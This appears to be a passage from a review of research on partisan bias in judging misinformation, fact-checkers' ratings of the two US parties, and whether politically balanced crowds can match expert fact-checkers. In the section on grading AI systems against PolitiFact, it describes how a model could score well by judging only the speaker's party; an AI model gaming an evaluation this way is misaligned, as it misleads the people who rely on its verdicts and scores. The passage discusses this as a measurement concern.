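Familiarity may also explain part of the gap. In the six experiments that measured it, Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to call a headline true if they recognised it. They note that people may have already seen more of the headlines that suited their party, in which case some of the apparent party loyalty is an effect of repetition.

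### Does skill with numbers make it worse?

The best-known evidence for motivated reasoning is an experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave people a difficult problem that involved judging cause and effect from a study's results. For example, 200 of 300 patients who used a skin cream might have improved, compared with 100 of 125 who did not. The cream looks effective because 200 is more than 100, but only 67% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 80% of those who didn't.

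Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret the same data, presented as results for either a skin-rash treatment or a ban on guns. People with high numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to use numbers, did substantially better than others on the skin-rash version. On the gun-ban version, answers were less accurate and divided along political lines, most sharply among the most numerate. The researchers concluded that these people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their politics.

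That finding, which would suggest that hiring cleverer raters won't solve the problem, has not held up well. Sultan and colleagues report that later studies with large, representative samples failed to reproduce it. Their pooled data show more partisan bias among people who score higher on a test of analytical thinking, by 0.16, but they advise caution because the effect is small. Gawronski and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis of headline data in which analytical thinking improved discernment and had no relation to partisan bias.

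The original gun experiment is also a weak basis for claims about partisans in general, because Ditto and colleagues calculated a bias of 0.35 among conservatives and only 0.07 among liberals.

Even if the small pooled effect is real, analytical raters are probably still the better choice. In the headline experiments, analytical thinking had a larger effect on discernment (0.66) than on partisan bias. A developer could hire raters for analytical skill and address their partisan bias separately.

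### Why most experiments cannot separate motives from beliefs

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that the two most common designs in this research cannot show that motivation caused the result. One design keeps a study's methods fixed and changes its outcome, as in the death penalty and gun experiments. The other keeps a message fixed and changes the party that endorses it, as in the welfare experiment.

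Both designs use random assignment, which normally allows a conclusion about causes, but they can isolate the effect of a motive only if the researchers' change affects answers solely through that motive. Changing "the ban reduced crime" to "the ban increased crime" changes both whether a reader likes the result and whether it matches what the reader already believed. Changing a party label affects both loyalty and how credible the source seems. The experiments show the combined effect of these changes but don't show how much of it is due to motive.

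The pattern in Kahan and colleagues' gun experiment could appear even in people who only wanted the correct answer. Someone good at arithmetic will recheck a sum that gives a surprising total and may not bother when the total looks right. If they had a strong prior about gun bans, the same habit would lead them to examine an unexpected result more closely.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided the problem by giving people a new identity. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that supposedly matched them with Team Spain or Team Greece, but the researchers assigned the teams at random. Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece".

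Across two experiments with 1,411 US participants, people needed less convincing to accept statements that favoured their own team. Participants were assigned to teams at random, so systematic differences in prior knowledge cannot explain the result. This makes it much stronger evidence for motivation than the earlier designs could provide.

The experiment does not show how much of the gap between real parties comes from motivation, because Democrats and Republicans also have different knowledge, and party loyalty is presumably stronger than loyalty to Team Spain. Participants may also have been cheering for their team rather than reporting what they believed, since they lost nothing by praising it. Paying for accurate answers could help test this, but a smaller gap under payment would be ambiguous, because money might also make a motivated reasoner more careful.

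Other experiments suggest that partisans do respond to evidence. In *Facts Over Partisanship*, people received repeated messages from sources on both sides and learned from feedback which sources were reliable. They began by giving more weight to their own side, then updated their trust based on the evidence. The main finding of *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* is in its title. If hostility itself makes people resist evidence, the same person may reason fairly in one setting and defensively in another.

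### Choosing a remedy

If different priors are the main cause, the natural remedy is better evidence. If a developer gave raters sources and time to read them, the rater who started at 0.2 would soon reach the right verdict. The developer could also ask raters whether a cited source supports an answer instead of whether the answer is true, because two people with opposite beliefs about gun bans can agree on what a table of crime figures shows.

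Giving raters more evidence would help much less if they discount whatever they dislike. In that case, hiding political cues or giving raters a reason to care about being right might work better. Calming people down does not seem to be enough. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, reports on a study in which strategies for managing emotions failed to narrow the partisan divide over fact-checks. Hubeny told the Association for Psychological Science that few effective interventions target motivated reasoning.

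Cheering and differing priors need almost opposite remedies. Extra reading won't help a rater who cheers for their party but already knows the answer, though they might answer sincerely if accuracy affected their pay.

Developers can also combine raters from both parties without knowing why each side leans, because all three causes push the parties in opposite directions. The errors cancel fully only if both sides lean equally strongly on the claim being judged. Combining raters would not correct errors that come from ignorance both parties share, and in the headline experiments people of both parties still made many ordinary mistakes.

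## If one party is rated false more often, does that show bias?

A higher rate of false ratings for one party does not by itself show bias. Fact-checkers could rate its politicians false more often because they judge that party more harshly, because they pick its weakest statements to check, or because the party says more false things. The cause also matters for studies that compare lay people's ratings with fact-checkers' verdicts. If the verdicts lean towards one party, some of what those studies count as raters' partisan error may be the fact-checkers' own.

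### One result, three explanations

Suppose a fact-checker looks at 100 statements from each of two parties, and rates 60 of Party A's statements false but only 30 of Party B's. Each row of this table would produce that result:

| Explanation | False share of all statements | How the fact-checker picks statements | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | A 60%, B 30% | At random | All correct |
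| Biased choice | 30% for both | At random from B, but 3.5 times as likely to pick a false statement as a true one from A | All correct |
| Biased verdicts | 30% for both | At random | Correct for B, but 30 of A's 70 true statements rated false |

In general, the share of a party's checked statements that the fact-checker rates false is

v = s·h + (1 − s)·f

where s is the share of the checked statements that really are false, h is the chance that a false statement gets a false rating, and f is the chance that a true one does. The choice of statements determines s. If q is the false share of everything the party says, and the fact-checker is r times as likely to pick a false statement as a true one, then

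s/(1 − s) = r · q/(1 − q).

Published ratings give only v for each party. Checking another thousand statements in the same way would make the estimate of v more precise, but it would not separate the other quantities.

### The critics' case

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object to how fact-checkers choose and judge statements. They argue that ratings can mislead readers about a politician's overall honesty if the statements aren't chosen systematically. They also object to rating predictions, and to giving a single rating to a statement that contains several factual claims. A statement rated Half True might contain five assertions, some completely true and others false.

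*Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) examined a random sample of 858 checks and found that 33% gave one rating to several claims, while 11% rated claims that the researchers considered uncheckable, such as predictions. The researchers still thought that PolitiFact did well in general. Both practices leave room for partisan judgement, but a fact-checker could apply them equally to both parties.

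Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had a selection problem of their own, because they drew on outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. According to Nieminen and Sankari, she also argued that fact-checking exists to inform people about particular claims, not to show who lies most. This is a good defence of individual articles, but it doesn't support conclusions drawn from the totals. PolitiFact itself publishes running totals, and its scorecard for national politics lists 54% of 6,643 checks as Mostly False or worse.

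Conservative media monitors base their case for bias on the totals. According to NewsBusters' *PARTISAN TILT* (2025), PolitiFact rated Republican officials Mostly False or worse in 110 of 130 checks (85%) from January to October 2025, and Democratic officials in 13 of 45 (29%). NewsBusters belongs to the Media Research Center, a conservative group, but its figures are useful as a count. Excluding the 54 checks of President Trump lowers the Republican figure only to 79% (60 of 76).

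The figures for shorter periods are much less stable. NewsBusters' *Zero Lies! So Far in 2026, PolitiFact Implies the Democrats NEVER Mangle* (2026) emphasized that none of the 11 checks of Democrats in the first quarter of 2026 ended in a false rating, compared with 22 of 32 checks of Republicans. Eleven checks are too few to support a conclusion, and the Democratic figure later rose. A column in the Daily Mining Gazette (2026) put it at 31% for the first half of the year, against 71% for Republicans, and *PolitiFact TILTS Dramatically Against Trump and Republicans In Its 'Fact Checking'* (Graham, 2026) reported 14 of 37, or 38%, by the end of August.

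Some complaints are about which claims get checked. The Federalist (2016) objected that PolitiFact had checked Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential candidate, five times for saying that Barack Obama had apologised for the United States abroad. Each check added a false rating to the Republican total. Other complaints are about the verdicts. NewsBusters' *PolitiFact Uses Double Standard On Experts To Benefit Elizabeth Warren* disputed a Half True for the Republican Nikki Haley, who had compared the US and Chinese navies by number of ships, whereas PolitiFact's experts preferred measures such as tonnage. Examples like these can show that a particular decision was questionable, but showing a pattern would also require looking for similar decisions that hurt Democrats.

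Many Republicans share the critics' view. Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019) reports a 2019 Pew survey in which 70% of Republicans thought that fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats and 47% of independents. This gap fits all three explanations. People more readily accept claims that suit their views, so Republicans would probably distrust even accurate fact-checkers who often rated their politicians false, and Democrats would probably trust fact-checkers who were biased in their favour.

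Distrust of fact-checks may not be only about the experts. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared expert warnings with notes from ordinary users in an experiment. Replacing the warning with a note raised trust by 2 to 4 percentage points among Trump supporters and by 5 to 7 among Biden supporters. If the experts' politics were the main problem, trust should have risen more among Trump supporters than among Biden supporters.

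### The fact-checkers' reply

PolitiFact says its totals reflect what politicians say. Its editor wrote in *PolitiFact is not biased* (Holan, 2018) that the organisation rates each statement separately and does not try to balance the numbers. If one party makes a series of inaccurate statements, PolitiFact tends to check that party more. In 2025, The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, printed a reply from PolitiFact's Ellen Hine, who added that PolitiFact also pays more attention to the party in power.

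PolitiFact checked Republicans almost three times as often as Democrats in 2025, partly because Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. That doesn't explain why a larger share of the checks on Republicans ended in a false rating. Holan's rule also makes the totals harder to interpret. If fact-checkers search hardest where they expect falsehoods, r may rise for whichever party they already distrust, even if the distrust is unjustified.

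The choice of claims can also affect the parties unequally without any political motive. For *The truth game*, Cazzamatta (2025) interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 articles from eight countries. Fact-checkers wanted claims that can be checked in principle, have enough evidence available and have spread widely. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) reports that fact-checkers covered every rumour in its sample about improbable election results but comparatively few about voter suppression, apparently because first-person accounts are harder to disprove. In recent American elections the right has been more likely to allege rigged results and the left to allege voter suppression, so fact-checkers who prefer easily disproved claims could appear to favour Democrats.

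The totals can depend heavily on who chooses the claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts that users of X had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and rated 51.4% of them true. On PolitiFact's national scorecard, 33% of the verdicts other than Half True are True or Mostly True. The judges and topics also differ, but much of the gap is presumably because PolitiFact looks for falsehoods, while the X users asked about whatever they doubted.

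A PolitiFact article from June 2026 has also come up in the dispute, but it has no bearing on it because it gives no figures on how anyone rated either party. Graham (2026), in *LOL! PolitiFact Checkers Look Ridiculous Claiming We're So Fair and Nonpartisan!*, treated the article as a claim of fairness. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) is a conference report. It quotes a speech in which Holan, who now directs the International Fact-Checking Network, complained of accusations of bias despite "every effort to be fair and nonpartisan". Its figures cover only the size and finances of the field. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checkers, 27 below the 2024 peak, and three-quarters of the more than 100 that the network surveyed were financially vulnerable or in crisis.

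### Changing the judge

If the gap between the parties exists only because fact-checkers are liberal, it should disappear when someone else does the judging. Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues tested this in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 people who used Twitter during the 2020 election campaign, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

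The researchers then looked at the news sites that each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, and so did politically balanced groups of lay people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to another MIT Sloan article, the difference remained when only Republicans rated the sites. This version of the test is the most persuasive, because partisan bias among Republican raters should have made conservative sites look better.

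The study rules out liberal raters as the sole cause of the gap in sharing. But it used ratings of sites rather than individual claims, and a low-quality site still publishes some true stories. Lay people may also distrust a site because they have never heard of it, which would lower the ratings of small conservative sites regardless of their accuracy. The Trump group's behaviour could explain why more of its users were suspended without any political bias, but the researchers accept that Twitter may also have been biased. Rand also cautioned that these users do not represent Americans in general.

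Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts. They used Community Notes, a system in which X users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The data covered 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. The researchers inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

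Their main result is that Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. It is the product of two ratios:

| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes that became helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

The first ratio depends on which posts the note-writers chose to look at. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) warns that note-writers are self-selected and may lean politically to one side. A left-leaning group would propose more notes on Republicans' posts even if both parties misled people equally often.

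The second ratio is harder to explain this way. If Democrats were proposing extra notes out of hostility, many of those notes would presumably be weak and fail to win the required agreement across camps. Notes on Republicans' posts should then have succeeded less often, but they succeeded more often. This held after the researchers adjusted for the topic and for the poster's follower count, verified status and number of posts.

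A count of misleading posts still doesn't show how often each party's supporters post misleading claims. Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans post more, using a random sample of 474,394 English posts, and found that Democrats do. But that sample includes posts on everyday topics such as football and dinner. A better baseline would be the number of factual claims each party's supporters make, weighted by how many people see them, since nobody can write a note on a post they haven't seen. Community Notes data can't be used to calculate the share of accurate posts either, because, as Wack and Warren point out, X never displays notes that confirm a post. The right-leaning people who rate notes may also not be typical conservatives.

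Both studies mostly concern ordinary users, while the dispute over PolitiFact concerns politicians. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that 11.3% of the links shared by Republican members of Congress in 2020–2022 went to untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.3% for Democrats. However, those figures rely on expert ratings of the sites, so a critic can again object that the raters may be biased.

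*Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (Mosleh and Rand, 2022) provides better evidence about PolitiFact. Twitter users who followed politicians with worse PolitiFact records shared lower-quality news, even as rated by a politically balanced group of lay people, and even after adjusting for the users' ideology. If PolitiFact's ratings reflected only party, they should have predicted little about the quality of the news users shared once ideology was accounted for. The ratings therefore seem to contain information about accuracy, though they could also be somewhat biased.

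A real difference between the parties probably explains part of the gap in PolitiFact's ratings, but these studies don't show how much. If every verdict in NewsBusters' 2025 count was correct and r was the same for both parties, the odds that a Republican official's statement was false would be 13.5 times the odds for a Democratic official's. The other studies can't confirm or refute that figure, because their ratios range from 2.3 for posts with helpful notes to more than 30 for links from members of Congress. A direct test would draw statements at random from each party's speeches, remove the speakers' names and give a politically balanced panel the time and sources to rate them.

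### Equal treatment and equal accuracy

Using AI to rate posts does not settle whether the difference reflects bias. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million fact-checking requests that people made on X to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI assistant. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and the reverse was true of Perplexity, but the paper reports that both assistants rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the assistants' ratings may not be independent of human fact-checkers' judgments. Language models learn from text that includes published fact-checks, and both assistants can search the web for more.

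Researchers also use fact-checkers' verdicts to grade AI systems. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models against PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. If PolitiFact's verdicts favor one party, a model can raise its score by favoring the same party. Even if every verdict is right, a model can score well by looking only at the speaker's party and ignoring the claim. On the claims in NewsBusters' 2025 count, a model that answered "false" for every Republican and "not false" for every Democrat would match PolitiFact 142 times out of 175, or 81%.

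One might try to prevent this by requiring a judge to rate the same share of each party's claims false. But that is a test of equal treatment, and it can conflict with accuracy. Suppose that 60 of Party A's 100 claims and 30 of Party B's really are false:

| | Rated false, Party A | Rated false, Party B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 60 | 30 | None |
| Balanced judge | 45 | 45 | Accepts 15 of A's false claims and rejects 15 of B's true claims |

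The accurate judge fails the test, while the balanced judge passes it even though all its errors help Party A. The balanced judge is also 85% accurate for both parties, so comparing accuracy would not reveal its bias either. Developers therefore need to report, for each party, how many false claims a judge accepts and how many true claims it rejects. These figures would also reveal the bias of the judge that goes by party label, which rejects every true Republican claim and accepts every false Democratic one.

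Measuring those errors requires an answer key that both sides have reason to trust. Without one, a developer can still give a judge the same claim twice, attributed to a different party each time, and see whether the verdict changes. This detects bias based on the speaker's party, but a judge that called every claim false would pass.

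## Can a politically balanced crowd match the experts?

A politically balanced crowd, in which the two main parties carry equal weight, can sometimes agree with fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agree with each other. But it does clearly worse than a fact-checker on new stories from unreliable sites. Balancing the crowd removes partisan error only when the two parties err by the same amount in opposite directions, and it doesn't correct errors that both parties share.

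### Headlines against research

The most encouraging evidence on individual articles comes from Allen and colleagues. Facebook gave them 796 links that its systems had picked because they concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or had spread widely. The researchers removed dead links and articles whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, then drew 207 at random from the rest. They could not audit Facebook's selection, but these articles were probably a harder test than most. The crowd did much better when they repeated the analysis on headlines that researchers had chosen for an older study.

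Three professional fact-checkers read each article in full and spent up to 30 minutes researching it. In February 2020, 1,128 Americans recruited through MTurk each rated 20 articles, spending an average of 36 seconds on each. These lay raters saw only the headline and opening sentence, except that half also saw the publisher's web address. Both groups used the same seven scales, including whether the article was true, reliable and unbiased, and the researchers averaged these into an accuracy score from 1 to 7. They then simulated balanced crowds by repeatedly drawing equal numbers of lay raters who preferred each party.

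The fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, 0.69 for the 98 non-political articles and 0.56 for the 109 political ones. The kappa of 0.38 mentioned earlier measures their agreement when choosing between "true", "misleading", "false" and "not sure". All three chose the same category for 49% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 9%.

Allen and colleagues used the 0.62 as the crowd's benchmark. Average ratings from crowds of eight who saw the publisher correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, and those from crowds of 12 who didn't see it correlated at 0.57. Neither correlation was significantly below the benchmark. With crowds of 22 who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above the benchmark. Ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

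### A stricter benchmark

This comparison favours the crowd, because 0.62 is the correlation between two individual fact-checkers, while the crowd's figures are correlations with the average of three. An average is less noisy than a single person's scores, so it is easier to correlate with. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with each other, and all of them used the scale equally widely, the fourth's correlation with the average would be

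0.62 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3] = 0.72.

By that standard, the crowd of 22 falls just short. The crowd of eight does noticeably worse, since the 95% interval around its result of 0.58 runs from 0.51 to 0.65.

The same calculation gives 0.77 for non-political articles and 0.67 for political ones, because the fact-checkers agree less with one another about politics. Allen and colleagues found that the crowd agreed with the fact-checkers equally well on both kinds. A crowd of 22 would therefore agree with the fact-checkers much less than a fourth fact-checker would on non-political articles, and about as much on political ones.

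### Articles that divided the fact-checkers

A developer can't use a correlation to decide which articles to label true, so Allen and colleagues also used the crowd's scores to predict whether "true" was the fact-checkers' most common verdict. With 26 raters, the area under the curve was 0.86 when raters saw the publisher and 0.83 when they did not. Chance is 0.5.

The crowd did much worse on articles that had divided the fact-checkers. The area under the curve was 0.90 to 0.92 for the 102 articles on which they were unanimous, but 0.74 to 0.78 for the other 105. With the best cutoff for turning scores into verdicts, the crowd was right on 82.6% of unanimous articles and 74.2% of the rest.

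Some of this drop must come from the answer key. If two fact-checkers call an article true and the third calls it misleading, a crowd that sides with the third is marked wrong. On about 18 of the articles, all three disagreed, so there was no majority to match. But a developer would most want help with the articles on which fact-checkers disagree, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are. A crowd that does well on average may add little on the claims that divide experts.

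### Would a crowd of Democrats do better?

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did. The gap also appeared on non-political articles, so a partisan lean can't fully explain it. Allen and colleagues warn that their sample did not represent the country, and a crowd recruited differently might show a different gap.

Yet crowds made up only of Democrats did not significantly outperform balanced crowds of the same size (p = 0.35 for the correlation and 0.18 for the area under the curve). Neither did balanced crowds drawn only from people with more political knowledge, or only from those who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking. The researchers' explanation is that weaker raters make many random mistakes, which cancel out in a large enough crowd, while what they do know still contributes.

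A non-significant difference does not prove that the crowds are equally good, and crowds selected from any of the three better-performing groups needed only about half as many people to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. But at nine cents a rating, doubling the crowd is cheap. A balanced crowd also protects a developer if the fact-checkers lean towards the Democrats.

### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

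A second study from the same year reached a much less favourable conclusion. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) collected 135 popular articles from low-quality sites, some left-leaning, some right-leaning and some with no clear lean. Professional fact-checkers and ordinary Americans evaluated each article within 72 hours of its publication. The ordinary Americans provided 12,883 evaluations, or about 95 per article.

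The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the right answer. Their benchmark was how often one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others, which was 72.8% of the time. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), an article by two members of the team, reports that balanced crowds stayed below 63%. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning method for combining the ratings reached 68%, against a benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test, but most of the methods tested did no better than a simple vote.

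Sanderson and Tucker think the choice of articles could explain much of the difference between the two studies. The Facebook sample included articles from mainstream outlets, and 59 of its 207 articles came from sites that an outside rating service considered at least mostly factual. A crowd could score well on that sample partly by separating ordinary news from dubious news. Every article in Godel and colleagues' sample came from a dubious site, so the crowd had to work out which of the dubious stories were true. Showing the publisher raised the crowd's correlation by only 0.03 to 0.06 in Allen and colleagues' experiment, but a headline's style and subject may reveal much of the same information.

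Timing also differed. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so some raters may already have known how the story turned out, and the fact-checkers could look up earlier fact-checks. Neither group has that advantage with a new story, so it isn't obvious how much a story's newness widens the gap between them. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, report that lay people still accurately judged recent statements about COVID-19, although these raters also had to provide evidence for their answers.

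Godel and colleagues showed raters whole articles, whereas Allen and colleagues showed them only a headline and one sentence. A full article gives raters more to check, but the extra length can also make a well-written false article more persuasive. Neither study varied all three factors, so the results can't show how much each one matters.

The studies also disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. Godel and colleagues compared one fact-checker with the combined verdict of the rest, which is close to the stricter standard of 0.72 calculated above. Allen and colleagues compared fact-checkers in pairs. Under the stricter comparison, both studies would have found that the crowd did worse than a single expert, by a small margin on Facebook's mixture of articles and by about ten percentage points on fresh articles from poor sources. Even the second figure may understate the difference,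 since Sanderson and Tucker note that their fact-checkers relied on internet research and did not contact original sources.

*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research and reaches an optimistic conclusion. Three of its four authors had also worked on the Facebook study, so it is not an independent judgment of which result is more typical.

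### Rating outlets instead of articles

Crowds seem to match experts most closely when they judge news outlets. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019), who later co-authored the Facebook study, asked roughly 2,000 Americans and eight professional fact-checkers how much they trusted 60 news sites. The sites were mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that publish fabricated stories. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the lay ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.90. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) reports that every mainstream outlet scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake site, except Salon in one of the study's two surveys.

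*Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand) repeated the exercise with 984 Americans and found a similar result. The balanced crowd's correlation with the fact-checkers was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for Democrats alone and 0.73 for Republicans alone. Including Republicans at equal weight therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.01, even though they agreed with the fact-checkers much less than Democrats did.

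These correlations are much higher than those for articles, but they overstate how well people judge quality, because most of the agreement came from lay people and fact-checkers both giving very low ratings to hyperpartisan and fake sites. According to Nieman Lab, they disagreed much more about which mainstream outlets deserved trust. Republicans also trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but most people in both parties distrusted the unreliable sites.

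Much of that distrust came from never having heard of the sites. Only about 15% of respondents recognised the hyperpartisan sites and 9% the fake ones, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and those who did trusted them far more. Among people familiar with the sites, Republicans gave hyperpartisan sites an average trust score of 0.45 and mainstream sites 0.40, while Democrats gave them 0.38 and 0.57. Weighting the two parties equally gives mainstream sites a narrow lead, 0.485 to 0.415.

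People who know a hyperpartisan site are often its readers, so they may view it unusually favourably. Even so, the crowd's success appears from the figures to have depended on a rule of thumb, distrusting unfamiliar outlets, that happened to work on these sites. That rule would penalise a careful new outlet and miss a false story from a familiar one. It is also little help in judging AI systems, because a chatbot's answer often names no outlet. The closest test of judging such answers is the half of Allen and colleagues' experiment in which raters saw no publisher.

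### Statements by politicians

Partisan error is easier to see when the speaker's party is known. In *Crowdsourcing truthfulness* (La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2020), ten American raters scored each of 120 statements by US politicians that PolitiFact had already rated. Raters tended to trust statements that fitted their own politics, even ones that experts had marked false. The average of the ten scores still tracked PolitiFact's six levels fairly well.

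A serious problem with that agreement is that many raters had probably just looked up the answer. They had to give a web address as evidence, and more than 70% of the addresses pointed to PolitiFact, according to the researchers' later summary, La Barbera, Soprano and colleagues' *Fact-Checking at Scale with Crowdsourcing*. In their next experiment, the researchers removed PolitiFact from the search results.

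*Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024) lists the accuracy of several such studies after reducing every rating to true or false. Accuracy was 84% in the 2020 experiment and between 57% and 63% in three later ones, including the one that blocked PolitiFact. Copying may not explain all of the drop, because the later experiments also used different statements and longer questionnaires, but the 84% is not a sound estimate of how accurately a crowd can judge statements on its own.

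In the 2024 paper's own experiment, accuracy rose back to 82%. The experiment used 120 statements from 2022, ten raters per statement, a different recruitment platform and a simpler task in which people searched for evidence before answering. The researchers changed all of this at once, so they could not say which change helped. They also counted Half True as true and Mostly False as false. Fact-checkers' own verdicts are least dependable at that boundary, so some of the remaining errors may not be the crowd's.

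Democrats and Independents were each accurate 76% of the time and Republicans 65%, compared with 82% for the whole crowd. The researchers concluded that this confirms the importance of political diversity, but the difference may simply reflect group size. Only 22% of the raters were Republicans, so a typical statement had about two Republican ratings, five Democratic ones and three from Independents. A group of two to five people will usually be less accurate than a group of ten, whatever their politics. To show that diversity helped, the researchers would have had to compare mixed and single-party crowds of equal size. Allen and colleagues did this and found no significant advantage for the mixed crowd over Democrats alone.

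The 2024 crowd wasn't balanced either, since Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one. The effect of such an imbalance depends on how far each party leans.

### What balancing cancels

Suppose that people score claims for accuracy on a seven-point scale. On claims that favour camp A, members of camp A score 0.8 points too high on average and members of camp B score 0.6 points too low. If a share *p* of the crowd comes from camp A, the crowd's average error is

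0.8*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*).

With equal numbers from each camp, this is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. With 70% from camp A, it is 0.56 − 0.18 = 0.38.

Now suppose that the camps behave the same way with the roles reversed, so that on claims favouring camp B, its own members score 0.8 too high and members of camp A score 0.6 too low. The composition of the crowd then decides which side's claims get the better scores:

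| Crowd (A/B) | Error on claims favouring A | Error on claims favouring B | Advantage for A's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 70/30 | +0.38 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| 100/0 | +0.80 | −0.60 | 1.40 |

The balanced crowd makes the same error on claims favouring A as on claims favouring B, so no partisan error remains. The 70/30 crowd would score a claim favouring A more than half a point above an equally accurate claim favouring B.

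The general rule is easier to see if *a* and *b* stand for the two camps' average errors on a claim. The crowd's error is then

*m* + (2*p* − 1)*d*, where *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *d* = (*a* − *b*)/2.

Here *m* is the midpoint of the two camps' errors and *d* is half the distance between them. In the example, *m* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.7. When *p* is one half, the second term is zero no matter how large *d* is. If one camp scores two points too high and the other two points too low, for instance, the balanced crowd's average is correct. Polarisation alone therefore adds no error to a balanced crowd's average, but balancing the crowd does not reduce *m*.

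Epstein and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that real partisan leans can cancel like this. They told half of their participants that Facebook would receive the results and might use them to decide which outlets to promote, which gave people a reason to exaggerate. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings grew slightly, but the two parties' ratings shifted by about the same amount in opposite directions, and the balanced ratings agreed with the fact-checkers as well as before (0.88 against 0.87). However, people might exaggerate more, or less evenly, if a platform asked them directly.

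Equal numbers from each camp don't cancel out the bias when one camp favours its own side more strongly. Suppose camp A behaves as before, but camp B scores its own side's claims only 0.4 too high and the other side's only 0.2 too low. A 50/50 crowd would then score claims favouring A 0.3 too high and claims favouring B 0.1 too low, a 0.4 advantage for A. Such an imbalance can occur on particular topics even though the two sides' average bias is nearly the same in American experiments.

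Majority votes follow a similar pattern. In the earlier example of a slanted false claim, a majority vote of 101 people from the favoured party was wrong about 91% of the time. If the 101 voters were split as evenly as possible between the two parties, the majority would be wrong only about one time in six, which is about the same as for 101 people with no lean.

### Errors that both parties share

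If both camps score a claim 0.5 points too high, the crowd's error is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever the value of *p*. More raters do not help either. The next table assumes that individual scores vary around their camp's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the crowd's average:

| Camps' average errors | Crowd | 10 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters |
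|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 and −0.6 | 50/50 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| +0.8 and −0.6 | 70/30 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| +0.5 and +0.5 | Any | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With ten raters, random error makes up most of the total error in the first two rows, and switching from a 70/30 crowd to a balanced one helps only modestly. With a thousand raters, random error almost disappears, and the balanced crowd's typical error is less than a third of the 70/30 crowd's. Balance therefore matters most to developers who collect many ratings per claim, or who train a model on so many ratings that random errors average out across claims. In the third row, an error of half a point remains even with a larger crowd or a different mixture.

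Shared errors do occur. La Barbera and colleagues' 2024 paper cites earlier research in which raters generally overestimated how true statements were. The distrust of unfamiliar news sites is another example. Shared error may also explain why balanced crowds did so poorly on Godel and colleagues' fresh articles, although ignorance alone would produce the same result.

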